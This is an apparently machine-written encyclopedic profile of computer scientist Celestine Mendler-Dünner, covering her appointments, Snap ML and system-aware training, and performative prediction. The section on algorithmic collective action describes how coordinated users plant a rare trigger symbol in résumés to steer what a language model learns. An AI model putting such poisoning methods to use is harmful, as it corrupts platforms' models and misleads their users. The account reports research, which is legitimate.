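# Celestine Mendler-Dünner: career and research at ETH Zurich, IBM, Berkeley and Tübingen

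## Who is Celestine Mendler-Dünner, and what posts and honors has she held?

Celestine Mendler-Dünner (born 1990) is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Since September 2026 she has been a professor at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal technical university where she also earned her doctorate. She is known for two areas of research. As a doctoral student she designed methods for fitting models to data quickly on large computer systems, which contributed to Snap ML, an IBM software library. Since 2020 she has helped develop the theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that change the outcomes or people they are about.

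She published as Celestine Dünner up to 2018 and as Celestine Mendler-Dünner after that. Catalogs that drop the umlaut sometimes spell the earlier name Duenner or Dunner. Her research subject changed at about the same time as her name, so a search for the current name alone turns up mostly her work on prediction and society, and gives the impression that she came to those questions from outside engineering.

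### Model, training and loss

Both halves of her research rest on the same three ideas, and a small example is enough to introduce them. Take a program that estimates the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area. It multiplies the area by one number, b, and adds another, a:

estimated rent = a + b × area

This is a model, a program with numerical settings, or parameters, that someone fits to data so that the program can make predictions. The parameters here are a and b. Suppose the data are three flats of 40, 60 and 80 square meters, which rent for 1,000, 1,300 and 1,700 francs. With a = 200 and b = 20, the model's estimates are 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 francs. The first is right and the other two are 100 francs too high.

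A loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A common one is the average of the squared errors, here (0 + 10,000 + 10,000) / 3, or about 6,667. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from canceling out, and it gives one large error more weight than several small ones. Training means adjusting the parameters so that the loss falls. For these three flats, the lowest loss any formula of this shape can reach is about 556, with a at roughly 283 and b at 17.5. The estimates are then off by 17 to 33 francs.

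The general form looks like this, with θ (theta) standing for all the parameters together:

find the θ that minimizes L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

There are n examples. For each, x is the information available to the program (the floor area), y is the true outcome (the rent) and ℓ is the loss on that example.

A model with two parameters can be fitted to three flats with pencil and paper. Models in commercial use can have millions of parameters or far more, and their data may not fit into one machine's memory. Engineers then usually start from a guess, compute which small change to θ would lower the loss, make that change, and repeat this many thousands of times. Her doctorate dealt with the time this takes, which depends on both the arithmetic and how fast data can travel between memory, processors and machines. Her later research drops the formula's implicit assumption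 that the data stay the same whatever model is produced. If landlords begin to set their rents by the program's estimates, those estimates partly determine next year's rents, and a model that fitted last year's market may no longer fit.

### Zurich, Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute

Mendler-Dünner did her doctoral research at ETH Zurich in collaboration with IBM Research, which has a laboratory just outside the city. Her thesis, finished in 2019, was on system-aware algorithms, which are training methods designed around the memory, processors and network of the computers that run them. In *AI Algorithms and their Impact on Society*, a May 2024 announcement of a podcast interview with her, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where she later worked, credited her with ten years of research in industry and academia. That would mean she started research in about 2014.

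After her doctorate, she spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, supported by a fellowship from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Her host was Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies machine learning in its social setting. The first work on performative prediction came out of this stay.

She then moved to Tübingen, Germany, to lead a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The institute is part of the Max Planck Society, which runs publicly funded research institutes outside the German universities. Her group belonged to the Social Foundations of Computation department, according to the biography on the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Celestine Mendler-Dünner* page. Hardt directs that department, so the move continued a collaboration that had begun in California. Her official biographies give both stays in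 whole years, two at Berkeley and two at the Max Planck Institute. Counting back from September 2023, when her next post began, puts her arrival in Berkeley around autumn 2019 and in Tübingen around autumn 2021.

### A founding member of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen

Mendler-Dünner's next post was at the new ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a non-profit company that opened in July 2023. The institute is part of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), an initiative of machine learning researchers who want a joint European laboratory for their field. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023) reports an endowment of 100 million euros from the Hector Foundation, a German charitable foundation, and 25 million euros from the state of Baden-Württemberg. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine learning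 researcher and Max Planck director, became scientific director, with plans to recruit up to 15 principal investigators, scientists who each lead an independent research group.

Mendler-Dünner was one of the first four. She and Wieland Brendel, who works on machine vision, started on 1 September 2023. Antonio Orvieto, who specializes in the mathematics of training, followed on 20 September, and Jonas Geiping, who works on the safety and efficiency of learning systems, on 15 October. All four received the title of Hector Endowed Fellow, named after the foundation. Her group, Algorithms and Society, was the only one of the four with society as its declared subject.

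Setting up the institute was part of her job. In the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's 2026 farewell notice, she said she had joined because the institute would be the first of its kind and she was keen to take part. She remembered the early work, which included the building, outreach and internal procedures, as demanding but enjoyable. She also valued having the academic freedom and money to work on questions of the common good that promise no immediate economic return. An employer's farewell notice is unlikely to include complaints, but her remark about money fits what is known of the institute's funding, and digital platforms are not obvious funders of research on how they affect their users.

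Alongside the new post, she remained a group leader at the Max Planck Institute and belonged to the Tübingen AI Center, a joint venture of the institute and the University of Tübingen. She was also a member of the cluster of excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", a large research program at the university. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen also lists two roles in doctoral training, as core faculty at the International Max Planck Research School and as an associate of the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems. The Max Planck Society and ETH Zurich run the center together, so she had a formal connection with her old university well before she returned to it. Outside Tübingen, she sat on the board of directors of EAAMO (Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization), an organization for researchers who apply algorithms and economic design to problems of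 inequality.

### Return to ETH Zurich

At its meeting of 3 and 4 December 2025, the ETH Board appointed Mendler-Dünner Associate Professor of Artificial Intelligence in ETH Zurich's Department of Computer Science (*18 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*, ETH Board, 2025). The board governs Switzerland's two federal technical universities and their sister research institutes, and it appoints ETH Zurich's professors on application from the university's president.

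The ETH Board, which made the appointment, named Mendler-Dünner an associate professor. The ELLIS Institute called her a full professor in the headline of its farewell notice, but that is a separate, higher grade at ETH Zurich. An associate professorship there is still neither junior nor temporary. Of the nine people the board newly appointed at ETH Zurich that day, five became assistant professors, two associate professors and two full professors. The other new associate professor, the planetary scientist Paolo Sossi, was already an assistant professor at the university. Mendler-Dünner moved to the same rank directly from leading a research group, without first holding an assistant professorship, where many scientists spend years proving themselves.

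The board called her a pioneer of responsible artificial intelligence and named three interests: decision-making in social contexts, incentives in digital markets, and the role of large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) in social applications. It did not mention fast training. Two years earlier, when she joined the ELLIS Institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems had described her interests as both building scalable systems and understanding their effect on society. Such releases give each new professor only one paragraph, so the omission doesn't prove that she has left the older subject behind. It does indicate that ETH Zurich wanted her for her work on the social effects of these systems.

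She left Tübingen for Zurich in September 2026, nine months after the board's decision. She remains affiliated with the ELLIS Institute as a Hector Endowed Fellow for a year after the move, until about autumn 2027.

### Honors and fellowships

Most of her prizes stem from her doctorate. Her dissertation won the ETH Medal, which ETH Zurich gives for outstanding theses. She also received the Fritz Kutter Prize, which the University of Basel's *Computer science graduate Florian Burkhardt receives Fritz Kutter Prize* (2025) describes as an annual award for practice-oriented computer science theses at Swiss universities. Her thesis was on faster training and written with IBM, so it fits that description well.

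IBM gave her a Research Division Award and an Eminence and Excellence Award. Because these are company awards for work done in IBM's own laboratories, they are good evidence that IBM valued the research, but weaker evidence of its standing among scientists elsewhere. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's biographies of her describe the Research Division Award, the Fritz Kutter Prize and the ETH Medal as recognition of "high industrial impact". That is a fair description of the first two, but the medal is an academic honor, which the university awards for a dissertation.

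The later distinctions are fellowships and memberships, which are awarded for promise as much as for finished work. In June 2023 the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Celestine Mendler-Dünner becomes fellow of Elisabeth-Schiemann-Kolleg* (2023) announced her selection for a mentoring network within the Max Planck Society. The network is named after Elisabeth Schiemann (1881–1972), a crop researcher who openly opposed the Nazi regime. It supports women scientists who have finished their postdoctoral years and aim to become tenured professors or research institute directors. It usually admits five fellows a year, as the Max Planck Society's *Elisabeth-Schiemann-Kolleg* (2025) explains, and nine Max Planck directors from the society's chemistry, physics and technology section serve as mentors. Selection is a distinction because there are so few places, but the network's purpose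 is to give fellows coaching, contacts, and advice from people who have served on appointment committees. Membership normally lasts five years and ends early when a fellow obtains a permanent job. Mendler-Dünner had been a fellow for about two and a half years when the ETH Board appointed her.

She is also an ELLIS Scholar. The wider European network, rather than the institute in Tübingen, grants this title to members who are early in their independent careers.

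## What did she work on at ETH Zurich and IBM Research?

In her doctoral thesis, *System-Aware Algorithms For Machine Learning* (2019), Mendler-Dünner argued that standard training methods waste a great deal of time because they don't account for the hardware they run on. The training data may be spread across several machines connected by a slow network. Inside each machine, a graphics processor (a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once) can do the arithmetic very fast, but its memory may hold only a fraction of the data.

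The thesis deals with generalized linear models, which are simple models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, as the rent formula above does. Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability, such as the chance that someone will click on an advertisement. A support vector machine uses the sum to sort cases into two classes, and Lasso is a version of the rent formula that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Companies used these models widely. They are also convenient for theory because their loss has no false low points, so a method that keeps making progress ends up at the best possible fit, and researchers can prove how quickly it gets there.

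The thesis had five examiners: Thomas Hofmann, whose group at ETH Zurich she did it in; Haris Pozidis of IBM Research; Martin Jaggi of EPFL, the federal university in Lausanne; Markus Püschel of ETH Zurich; and Moritz Hardt, soon to be her host in Berkeley. At least three of them, Hofmann, Pozidis and Jaggi, had worked on the research as co-authors of her papers. The papers of 2017 and 2018 also passed more independent review at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences.

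### Choosing which data to keep on a graphics processor

The thesis's approach is easiest to see when the data do not fit in memory, as with a 30-gigabyte data set and a graphics processor that has 8 gigabytes. The usual solution was to cut the data into blocks and load them one after another. Every pass then copied all 30 gigabytes over a slow connection and treated every block the same.

Not all of the data need to be in the accelerator's small memory. For instance, once a support vector machine classifies an email correctly by a wide margin, that email has no further influence on the parameters. In *Efficient Use of Limited-Memory Accelerators for Linear Learning on Heterogeneous Systems*, Dünner, Parnell and Jaggi (2017) worked out how to find the data that still matter and keep those in the small memory. Thomas Parnell was a colleague at IBM Research in Zurich.

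Their criterion is the duality gap. Nobody can directly measure how far the current model is from the lowest possible loss, because that loss is unknown until training is over. Generalized linear models, however, have a second problem, the dual, which involves making a certain number as large as possible. Any attempt at the dual gives a number no higher than the lowest possible loss, while the current model's loss is never below it. The duality gap is the difference between these two numbers. If the current loss is 120 and the dual value is 100, the model's loss is at most 20 above the minimum. The gap shrinks to zero as training nears its end.

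For these models the gap is also a sum, with one term for each column of the data table:

gap = gap₁ + gap₂ + … + gapₙ, where gapᵢ = αᵢ(w · aᵢ) + gᵢ(αᵢ) + gᵢ*(−w · aᵢ)

Each column aᵢ holds either one example or one input for all the examples, depending on how one sets up the problem, and αᵢ is the column's parameter. gᵢ is the part of the loss that depends on that parameter alone, and gᵢ* is a standard mathematical transformation of gᵢ. The vector w summarizes the model's current state. A program that has w can therefore compute a column's gap without reading the other columns, so the check takes little computation.

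A large gap means that the column still has much to contribute. Take eight columns with gaps of 10, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a graphics processor with room for two. The average gap is 2.5. The two largest average 8, which is 3.2 times as much. Dünner and her co-authors write ρ (rho) for this ratio, and they proved for a large class of these models that each round of training reduces the excess loss ε, the distance from the minimum, at least this fast:

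ε after the round ≤ (1 − ρθc) × ε before the round

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how thoroughly the graphics processor solves its part of the problem, and c is a constant that depends on the data and the model. Choosing columns at random gives ρ = 1 on average. If θc is 0.05, random choice guarantees that the excess loss falls by 5 percent per round, so reducing it to a hundredth of its initial value takes about 90 rounds. With ρ at 3.2, the loss falls by 16 percent per round and 27 rounds are enough.

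One round of the method goes like this:

1. The central processor, whose memory holds all the data, keeps a list of the latest known gap for every column. It selects the columns with the largest gaps, as many as the graphics processor has room for.
2. It copies over those that are not there yet, and they replace columns that have dropped out of the selection.
3. The graphics processor trains on its columns. Meanwhile, the central processor draws columns at random from the full data set and recomputes their gaps.
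4. When the graphics processor finishes, the program adds the changes to the model, and the next round begins with the updated list.

The list is always somewhat out of date because the model changes while the central processor is still working through the columns. This mattered little, since the method needed at most twice as many rounds as an ideal version with exact gaps, even with entries up to 20 rounds old on average. The copying also decreases during training as the selection stabilizes.

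Dünner and colleagues' main experiment used 40,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with about 200,000 inputs each. The data took up 30 gigabytes, and about a quarter of it fitted on the graphics processor. For Lasso and the support vector machine, they claim the method was ten times faster than every alternative they tried. It was also faster for ridge regression, a model that keeps all its inputs, but they don't claim a factor of ten there. Three of the alternatives (loading blocks in turn, choosing columns at random, and an older scheme with fixed priorities) ran on the same graphics processor with the same training routine, so the difference comes from the choice of which data to load. The fourth, training on the central processor alone, is a weaker test because it used only one of the eight cores.

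### Snap ML's three levels

In March 2018 IBM Research presented Snap ML, a software library for training generalized linear models, after two years of development. The first paper on it, *Snap Machine Learning* (Dünner, Parnell and colleagues, 2018), lists Dünner and Parnell as equal contributors. Pozidis and Nikolas Ioannou, also of IBM Research in Zurich, were on the team. The team argued that faster training saves money, since cloud companies bill by the hour. They also argued that an analyst who can train a model in a minute can try many variants in a day, or retrain whenever circumstances change.

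The library divides the work at three nested levels. At the outermost level, each machine trains on its own share of the data. From time to time, the machines exchange summaries of their changes over the network and combine them. These exchanges are slow, so making fewer of them can save time even if it increases the total computation.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a round of training takes one second and an exchange between machines over a slow network takes four. A hundred rounds, with an exchange after each, take 500 seconds. Now suppose the graphics processors within each machine share results among themselves in negligible time, but the machines contact one another only after every fifth round. Each machine then works for longer with outdated information about the others, so training might need 150 rounds. With only 30 exchanges, the total would be 150 + 120 = 270 seconds.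 On a fast network, where an exchange takes 0.05 seconds, the same change would raise the total from 105 seconds to about 152.

In *Snap ML*, the conference version of the paper, Dünner, Parnell and colleagues (2018) proved that the nested scheme can speed up training when communication is faster within a machine than between machines, and tested it on a billion examples with 16 graphics processors. Extra exchanges inside the machines helped little on a fast network, but on ordinary one-gigabit Ethernet they brought the training time close to that of the fast network. This is useful mainly to cloud customers, who don't usually get high-performance networking.

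*A Distributed Second-Order Algorithm You Can Trust* (Dünner, Lucchi, Hofmann, Jaggi and colleagues, 2018) also reduces communication between machines. Each machine uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, which allows better steps, so the machines need fewer exchanges. After each round, the program compares the predicted fall in the loss with the actual one and makes the next step larger or smaller accordingly.

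Snap ML's middle level divides the work between the central processor and the graphics processors inside one machine. In the first description of the library, the central processor picked the data by their duality gaps, as in the 2017 method. The large tests in the conference version instead relied on streaming, in which the machine copies the next chunk of data while the graphics processor trains on the current one. This works well only if copying takes no longer than training. With a standard connection, training on a chunk took 90 milliseconds and copying the next one took 318, so the graphics processor was idle most of the time. NVLink, a faster connection between the two types of processor in IBM's servers, cut the copying time to 55 milliseconds. Each chunk then took 90 milliseconds instead of 318, which made the process 3.5 times as fast.

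The innermost level spreads the calculations over the many cores of a single processor. Each step of the training routine changes only one parameter, so different cores can work on different parameters at once. The cores add their changes to a shared running total, and the graphics processor has a built-in operation that stops simultaneous additions from overwriting each other.

### The 2018 speed record

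IBM introduced Snap ML with a benchmark on click logs from Criteo, an online advertising company. IBM trained a logistic regression model on about 4.2 billion examples, with a million possible inputs, to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement. It used four servers, each with two of its own Power9 processors and four Nvidia V100 graphics processors. The run took 91.5 seconds, including the time to load the data.

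Google had the fastest published result until then, having trained the same kind of model to similar accuracy in 70 minutes with TensorFlow, its machine learning library, on 89 cloud machines. Dividing 70 minutes, or 4,200 seconds, by 91.5 seconds gives about 46, the figure in IBM's publicity.

The comparison is open to an obvious objection because both the hardware and the software were different. Google's machines had no graphics processors. Feldman (2018) explained in *New IBM Machine Learning Framework Demonstrates 46x Speedup* that Google had found graphics processors hardly helped with this task because they spent so much time waiting for data. Pozidis himself credited both the hardware and the software in an interview with the trade publication CIO Dive.

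Dünner and colleagues also compared the two systems on equal hardware, and Snap ML's lead was even larger. They ran TensorFlow on IBM's machines with Google's suggested settings, tuned the size of the batches in which it processes data, and found Snap ML more than 500 times faster. If that is relative to the 91.5-second run, TensorFlow must have needed over twelve hours. A gap that large suggests that TensorFlow was badly suited to the job, at least in this setup, so the comparison is a poor measure of Snap ML's algorithm.

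A smaller test supports the same conclusion. On a Criteo data set of about 46 million examples, Snap ML took around 20 seconds and TensorFlow around 500, each with one V100 graphics processor. But scikit-learn, a popular free library, took only about 200 seconds on a single core of the central processor, so TensorFlow was easy to beat on this test. Snap ML was about ten times faster than scikit-learn, but it had the advantage of a graphics processor.

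Part of the record is clearly due to the hardware. Judging by the streaming test, the run might have taken about 3.5 times as long without NVLink, which would cut the lead over Google from 46 times to about 13. This is a rough estimate, because the streaming test used one graphics processor and 200 million examples. The nested exchanges, for which the researchers had supplied new theory, probably contributed little, because they hardly helped on a fast network and the benchmark servers had one, according to CDRinfo's *IBM Sets Tera-scale Machine Learning Benchmark Record with POWER9 and GPUs*, a repost of IBM's announcement. The software still explains much of the 46-fold lead, but careful streaming and a routine written for graphics processors probably did more than the new mathematics, and TensorFlow's weakness on this task makes the result look better than it should.

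*SySCD* (Ioannou, Mendler-Dünner and Parnell, 2019), which used no graphics processors, gives cleaner evidence for system-aware design. It rearranged a standard training method so that cores read neighboring data together and work on their own copies of shared results. On the same central processors, the new method ran about five times faster on average than an optimized parallel version of the standard one, and over ten times faster than the best of three widely used programs.

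### What became of Snap ML

These figures describe the machines and programs of 2018 and 2019. Snap ML still exists, but IBM has since changed its purpose. At the time of the record it was still a laboratory project, and IBM planned a customer trial for later that year. By February 2021, according to Snap ML's *Release Notes*, it ran on Windows, macOS and Linux and could also train decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Most later features concerned ensembles, which combine many such trees, and the prediction speed of finished models. From April 2022 they included special support for IBM's z16 mainframe.

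In January 2025 IBM removed the library's MPI extension, which the researchers had used for the outermost of the three levels in the record run, spreading the work over four servers. That June, IBM (2025) updated its mainframe version of Snap ML for the Telum II chip, as part of a toolkit that lets customers run a model while a transaction is in progress. New versions have continued to appear, and PyPI's *Snap Machine Learning* page offers release 1.17.2 for both mainframes and ordinary computers. Mendler-Dünner had left IBM for Berkeley in 2019, before these changes.

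## What did she work on at Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute?

At Berkeley, Mendler-Dünner moved from studying fixed data to studying data that change in response to a model's predictions. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Similarly, a navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up.

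Economists had worried about this long before. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this debate in their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), and note that machine learning researchers had overlooked it.

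Moritz Hardt co-wrote most of her work on the subject. Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, who were also at Berkeley, joined them for the first two papers.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, added the missing feedback to the standard theory of training. Their main device is the distribution map, D(θ). For every possible setting θ of a model's parameters, it gives the data that would arise if someone put that model to use. The usual loss then becomes the performative risk:

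PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Here θ matters twice. It determines the predictions, and it also determines the data against which one checks them.

The common remedy for changing data is retraining. A firm fits a new model to the data that arose under the last one, puts it to use, and repeats:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model:

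θₛ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₛ)

Suppose a model predicts a single number, and the average outcome becomes 10 plus half the prediction. Retraining with squared-error loss sets each new prediction to the latest average outcome. A first prediction of 0 leads to an average of 10, so the next prediction is 10, followed by 15, 17.5 and 18.75. A prediction of 20 is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and each retraining halves the distance to it.

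Now suppose outcomes move by 1.5 for each unit of the prediction. Retraining from 0 gives 10, 25 and 47.5, and the predictions keep growing. A stable prediction still exists at −20, but retraining moves away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upward around its minimum. The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. In the example, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is that outcomes respond less than one for one.

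They also showed that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had to rule out this kind of sudden jump in the outcome.

A firm usually doesn't know its distribution map, so it can't easily check the condition in advance. It can check afterwards whether a model is stable by collecting data under the current model and seeing whether a newly trained one does better on that data.

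However, a stable model is not always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of an event is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, since the event then happens 75 percent of the time. A forecast of 83.3 percent is too high, because the event then happens only 76.7 percent of the time. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the higher forecast pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict.

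The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. Stable and optimal models are close when the feedback is weak and the loss function curves strongly, but in general they can be far apart. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a firm can predict well either by learning the patterns in the current data or by steering people toward behavior that is easier to predict. Most algorithms in the field still aim for either a stable or an optimal model, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research.

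### How often to release a new model

The convergence result above assumes that a firm sees all the data its model gives rise to before retraining. In practice, data often arrive one case at a time, and the firm must decide when to release an update. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues compared two release schedules. Under greedy deploy, the firm adjusts the model after every data point and releases it at once. Under lazy deploy, it makes many adjustments before each release and waits longer each time.

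Her background in optimization shows here, since the choice resembles the one in Snap ML about how often machines should exchange results. A release has downsides too, because it takes engineering work and users have to adapt to it, but unlike an exchange of results, it also changes the data.

Both schedules reach the stable model under the same condition as before, ε < γ/β, but they differ in how much data and how many releases they need. Suppose a firm wants to make the squared distance from the stable model 100 times smaller. Under the guarantee, greedy deploy needs roughly 100 times as many data points and releases. With lazy deploy, if the wait grows with the square of the number of releases so far, the firm needs only about 10 times as many releases but about 1,000 times as many data points.

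The better choice also depends on the strength of the feedback. For greedy deploy, the pull toward the stable point is γ − εβ instead of γ. In the example with the single number, this is 0.5 when outcomes move half as much as predictions and 0.1 when they move nine tenths as much. In simulations of that example, greedy deploy did better when feedback was weak and lazy deploy did better when it was strong, as expected. Lazy deploy also did better in a simulated credit market where feedback was far too strong for the theorem to apply. The applicants' starting data were real, but their reactions to the bank's model followed an assumed formula, so the experiment tests the algorithms, not how borrowers behave.

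The original theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whenever it is released. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends both schedules to data that also change over time. For greedy deploy, the average shortfall still vanishes in the long run if the drift shrinks at a rate of 1/tᵇ, where t is the round number and b is above 1. This condition is demanding because many markets never stop changing.

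Under both schedules, a firm learns a model's effects by releasing it. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang asked whether a firm could instead work out the effects from past records, by using the old predictions as an extra input when it trains a model of the outcomes. Most models always give the same prediction for the same applicant data, so the firm can't tell from the records whether a default came from the applicant's finances or from the interest rate that followed the prediction. The researchers found that a firm can separate the two if the predictions include some randomness, if they take only a few distinct values, or if the model is much more complex than the true relationship. In every case, the firm needs to have stored its predictions along with the outcomes.

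### Performative power

A traffic forecast that millions of drivers follow can change the traffic, while the same forecast from a tiny competitor hardly matters. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this observation into a measure of how much power a firm has over its users. Meena Jagadeesan was at Berkeley, and the other two had by then moved to Tübingen. Their definition is:

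P = the largest value, over all changes f the firm could make, of the average over users u of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is a user's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm made the change f. The investigator chooses the distance, dist, to suit the question. Suppose a video platform could change its ranking in two ways. The first would lead four video makers to lengthen their videos by 0, 2, 4 and 6 minutes, an average of 3. The second would lead each of them to add one minute. If these are the only possible changes, the platform's performative power over video length is 3 minutes.

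Hardt and colleagues proved that ordinary training on past data comes within 4 × L × P of the lowest possible performative risk, where L limits how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the data and P is the firm's performative power. A firm with almost no performative power therefore has almost nothing to gain from steering. They compare such a firm to a company in a competitive market that has to accept the going price.

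They then tested the definition in a simple model of a market where people alter their data to win a firm's approval. If approval is worth 100 francs to someone and their best alternative is worth 70, they will spend at most 30 francs on changes. Good alternatives thus limit even a monopolist's power, while the ability to personalize decisions increases it. When two firms offer identical services, the power of each can fall to zero, because users leave whichever firm demands more. This matches a classic result about price competition, which is a good sign for the definition. But it depends on users switching freely between identical services, which does not describe most large platforms well.

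Hardt and colleagues designed the measure for competition policy. Regulators traditionally define a market and then examine prices or market shares, which is hard to do for a free service that connects users, advertisers and sellers. Measuring performative power doesn't require prices or a defined market. If a regulator overlooks a competitor, the competitor's influence still shows up in how users react.

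An investigator also doesn't have to test every change a firm could make, since the effect of any one change gives a lower bound on the firm's power. Hardt and colleagues took such an effect from an older study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from second to first place added 0.0048 clicks per display. Ads in second place received about 0.023 clicks per display, so the move raised clicks by 21 percent. The calculation assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what others click on, which is plausible for searches. It covers only clicks, not whether users bought anything or were worse off. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm, and recommend the measure for flagging markets that deserve a closer look. Mendler-Dünner later took part in measurements on search engines.

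### Algorithmic collective action

Users can also influence the firm. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues asked how many people must coordinate their data to change what a firm's algorithm learns. Eric Mazumdar of the California Institute of Technology was new to the group, and Zrnic was again a co-author.

Their main strategy is to plant a signal. Suppose some freelancers want a job platform's model to recognize them as web developers. They all add the same unusual symbol to their résumés, and in the training data they list their skill as web development. If the plan works, the model will later label any résumé with the symbol as a web developer's. For a firm whose model fits its data as well as possible, the success rate S is at least:

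S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that would carry the signal anyway. If one résumé in 10,000 already has the symbol, a group that makes up 1 percent of the data succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. A group of 0.1 percent succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, but for a group of 0.01 percent the guaranteed success rate is close to zero. Rarity matters because the model learns what the symbol means only from résumés that contain it, and a tiny group can make up a large majority of those.

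In August 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected an error about firms whose models fit less well in the first version of the analysis. The correction does not affect the formula above because that formula is for the best possible fit.

For the experiment, they used 29,783 résumés from a freelance platform, 25,000 of them for training. They trained a small language model to assign up to ten computing skills to each résumé. As its signal, the group inserted a rare dash after every twentieth word. Over more than 2,000 training runs, they varied the group's size and checked how often the dash led the model to assign the target skill to résumés it had not seen.

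When members could change both the text and the skill label, the strategy worked reliably with less than 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. A platform may not let users choose their own labels, so in the second version members changed only their text, and only people who already had the target skill took part. For this to work, about 10 percent of the people with that skill had to join, or about 250 to 1,250 people. They made up roughly 1 percent of all résumés when the target skill was database administrator, 2 percent when it was web developer and 5 percent when it was software developer. Even then, the model reliably listed the target skill but did not reliably rank it first.

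As the theory predicts, the spacing of the dashes made little difference and longer training made the model easier to influence. These results are good evidence for the theory, but the experiment did not include a firm that looks for planted signals and removes them, and a rare symbol after every twentieth word would be easy to find.

People also need a reason to take part. Hardt and colleagues adapted a standard economic model in which outsiders share some of the benefits without doing any of the work. If joining costs 0.3 units and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile only if members' benefit exceeds 0.6 units. Below that level, someone has to subsidize the group. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner link the reward to the platform's influence, so coordination is most worthwhile on platforms whose predictions have large effects. For example, if a promotion by the platform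 adds 50 francs to a seller's revenue and the strategy succeeds 90 percent of the time, members gain at least 45 francs on average.

Later research no longer assumes a single group whose members all carry out the strategy correctly. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* repeats the résumé experiment with two groups, each with its own signal, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to more groups. With more than one group, success also depends on how well their targets agree. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), Karan, Kalle and colleagues study members who make mistakes, such as inserting the wrong symbol or putting it in the wrong place.

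A group also has to find a good strategy. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows that the number of members matters as well as their share of the platform's users, because a larger group can pool more data and better estimate what will work. One percent of a platform with ten million users is 100,000 people, so large platforms may be more vulnerable than small ones.

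### Is performativity a technical problem?

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) object that research on performative prediction treats a basic condition of social life as a technical challenge to solve. They give the example of a prosecutor's office that uses a model to decide which cases come first. The scores affect which witnesses investigators interview and which evidence they analyze, and so which cases turn out to be strong. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that the office should keep supervising and adjusting the whole arrangement rather than search for an equilibrium, and that the people with a stake in it, not technicians, should choose its goals.

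This is a fair criticism of the two papers from 2020, which are mainly about when retraining stabilizes. A model can be stable even when the outcome is bad. If a bank's high interest rates cause the defaults its model predicted, the model may fit the new data perfectly, and retraining will not reveal the problem.

The objection is weaker against the later work. In their survey, which predates the objection, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that arise under such a model never contradict it. They propose judging predictive systems by their performativity as well as their accuracy and the computation they require. By that standard, the quality of a bank's scores depends partly on how they affect borrowers. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner had already argued that these effects reveal a power relationship as well as making the algorithm's task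 harder. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also acknowledge in the survey that the framework leaves out some social effects, such as the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying people changes the categories.

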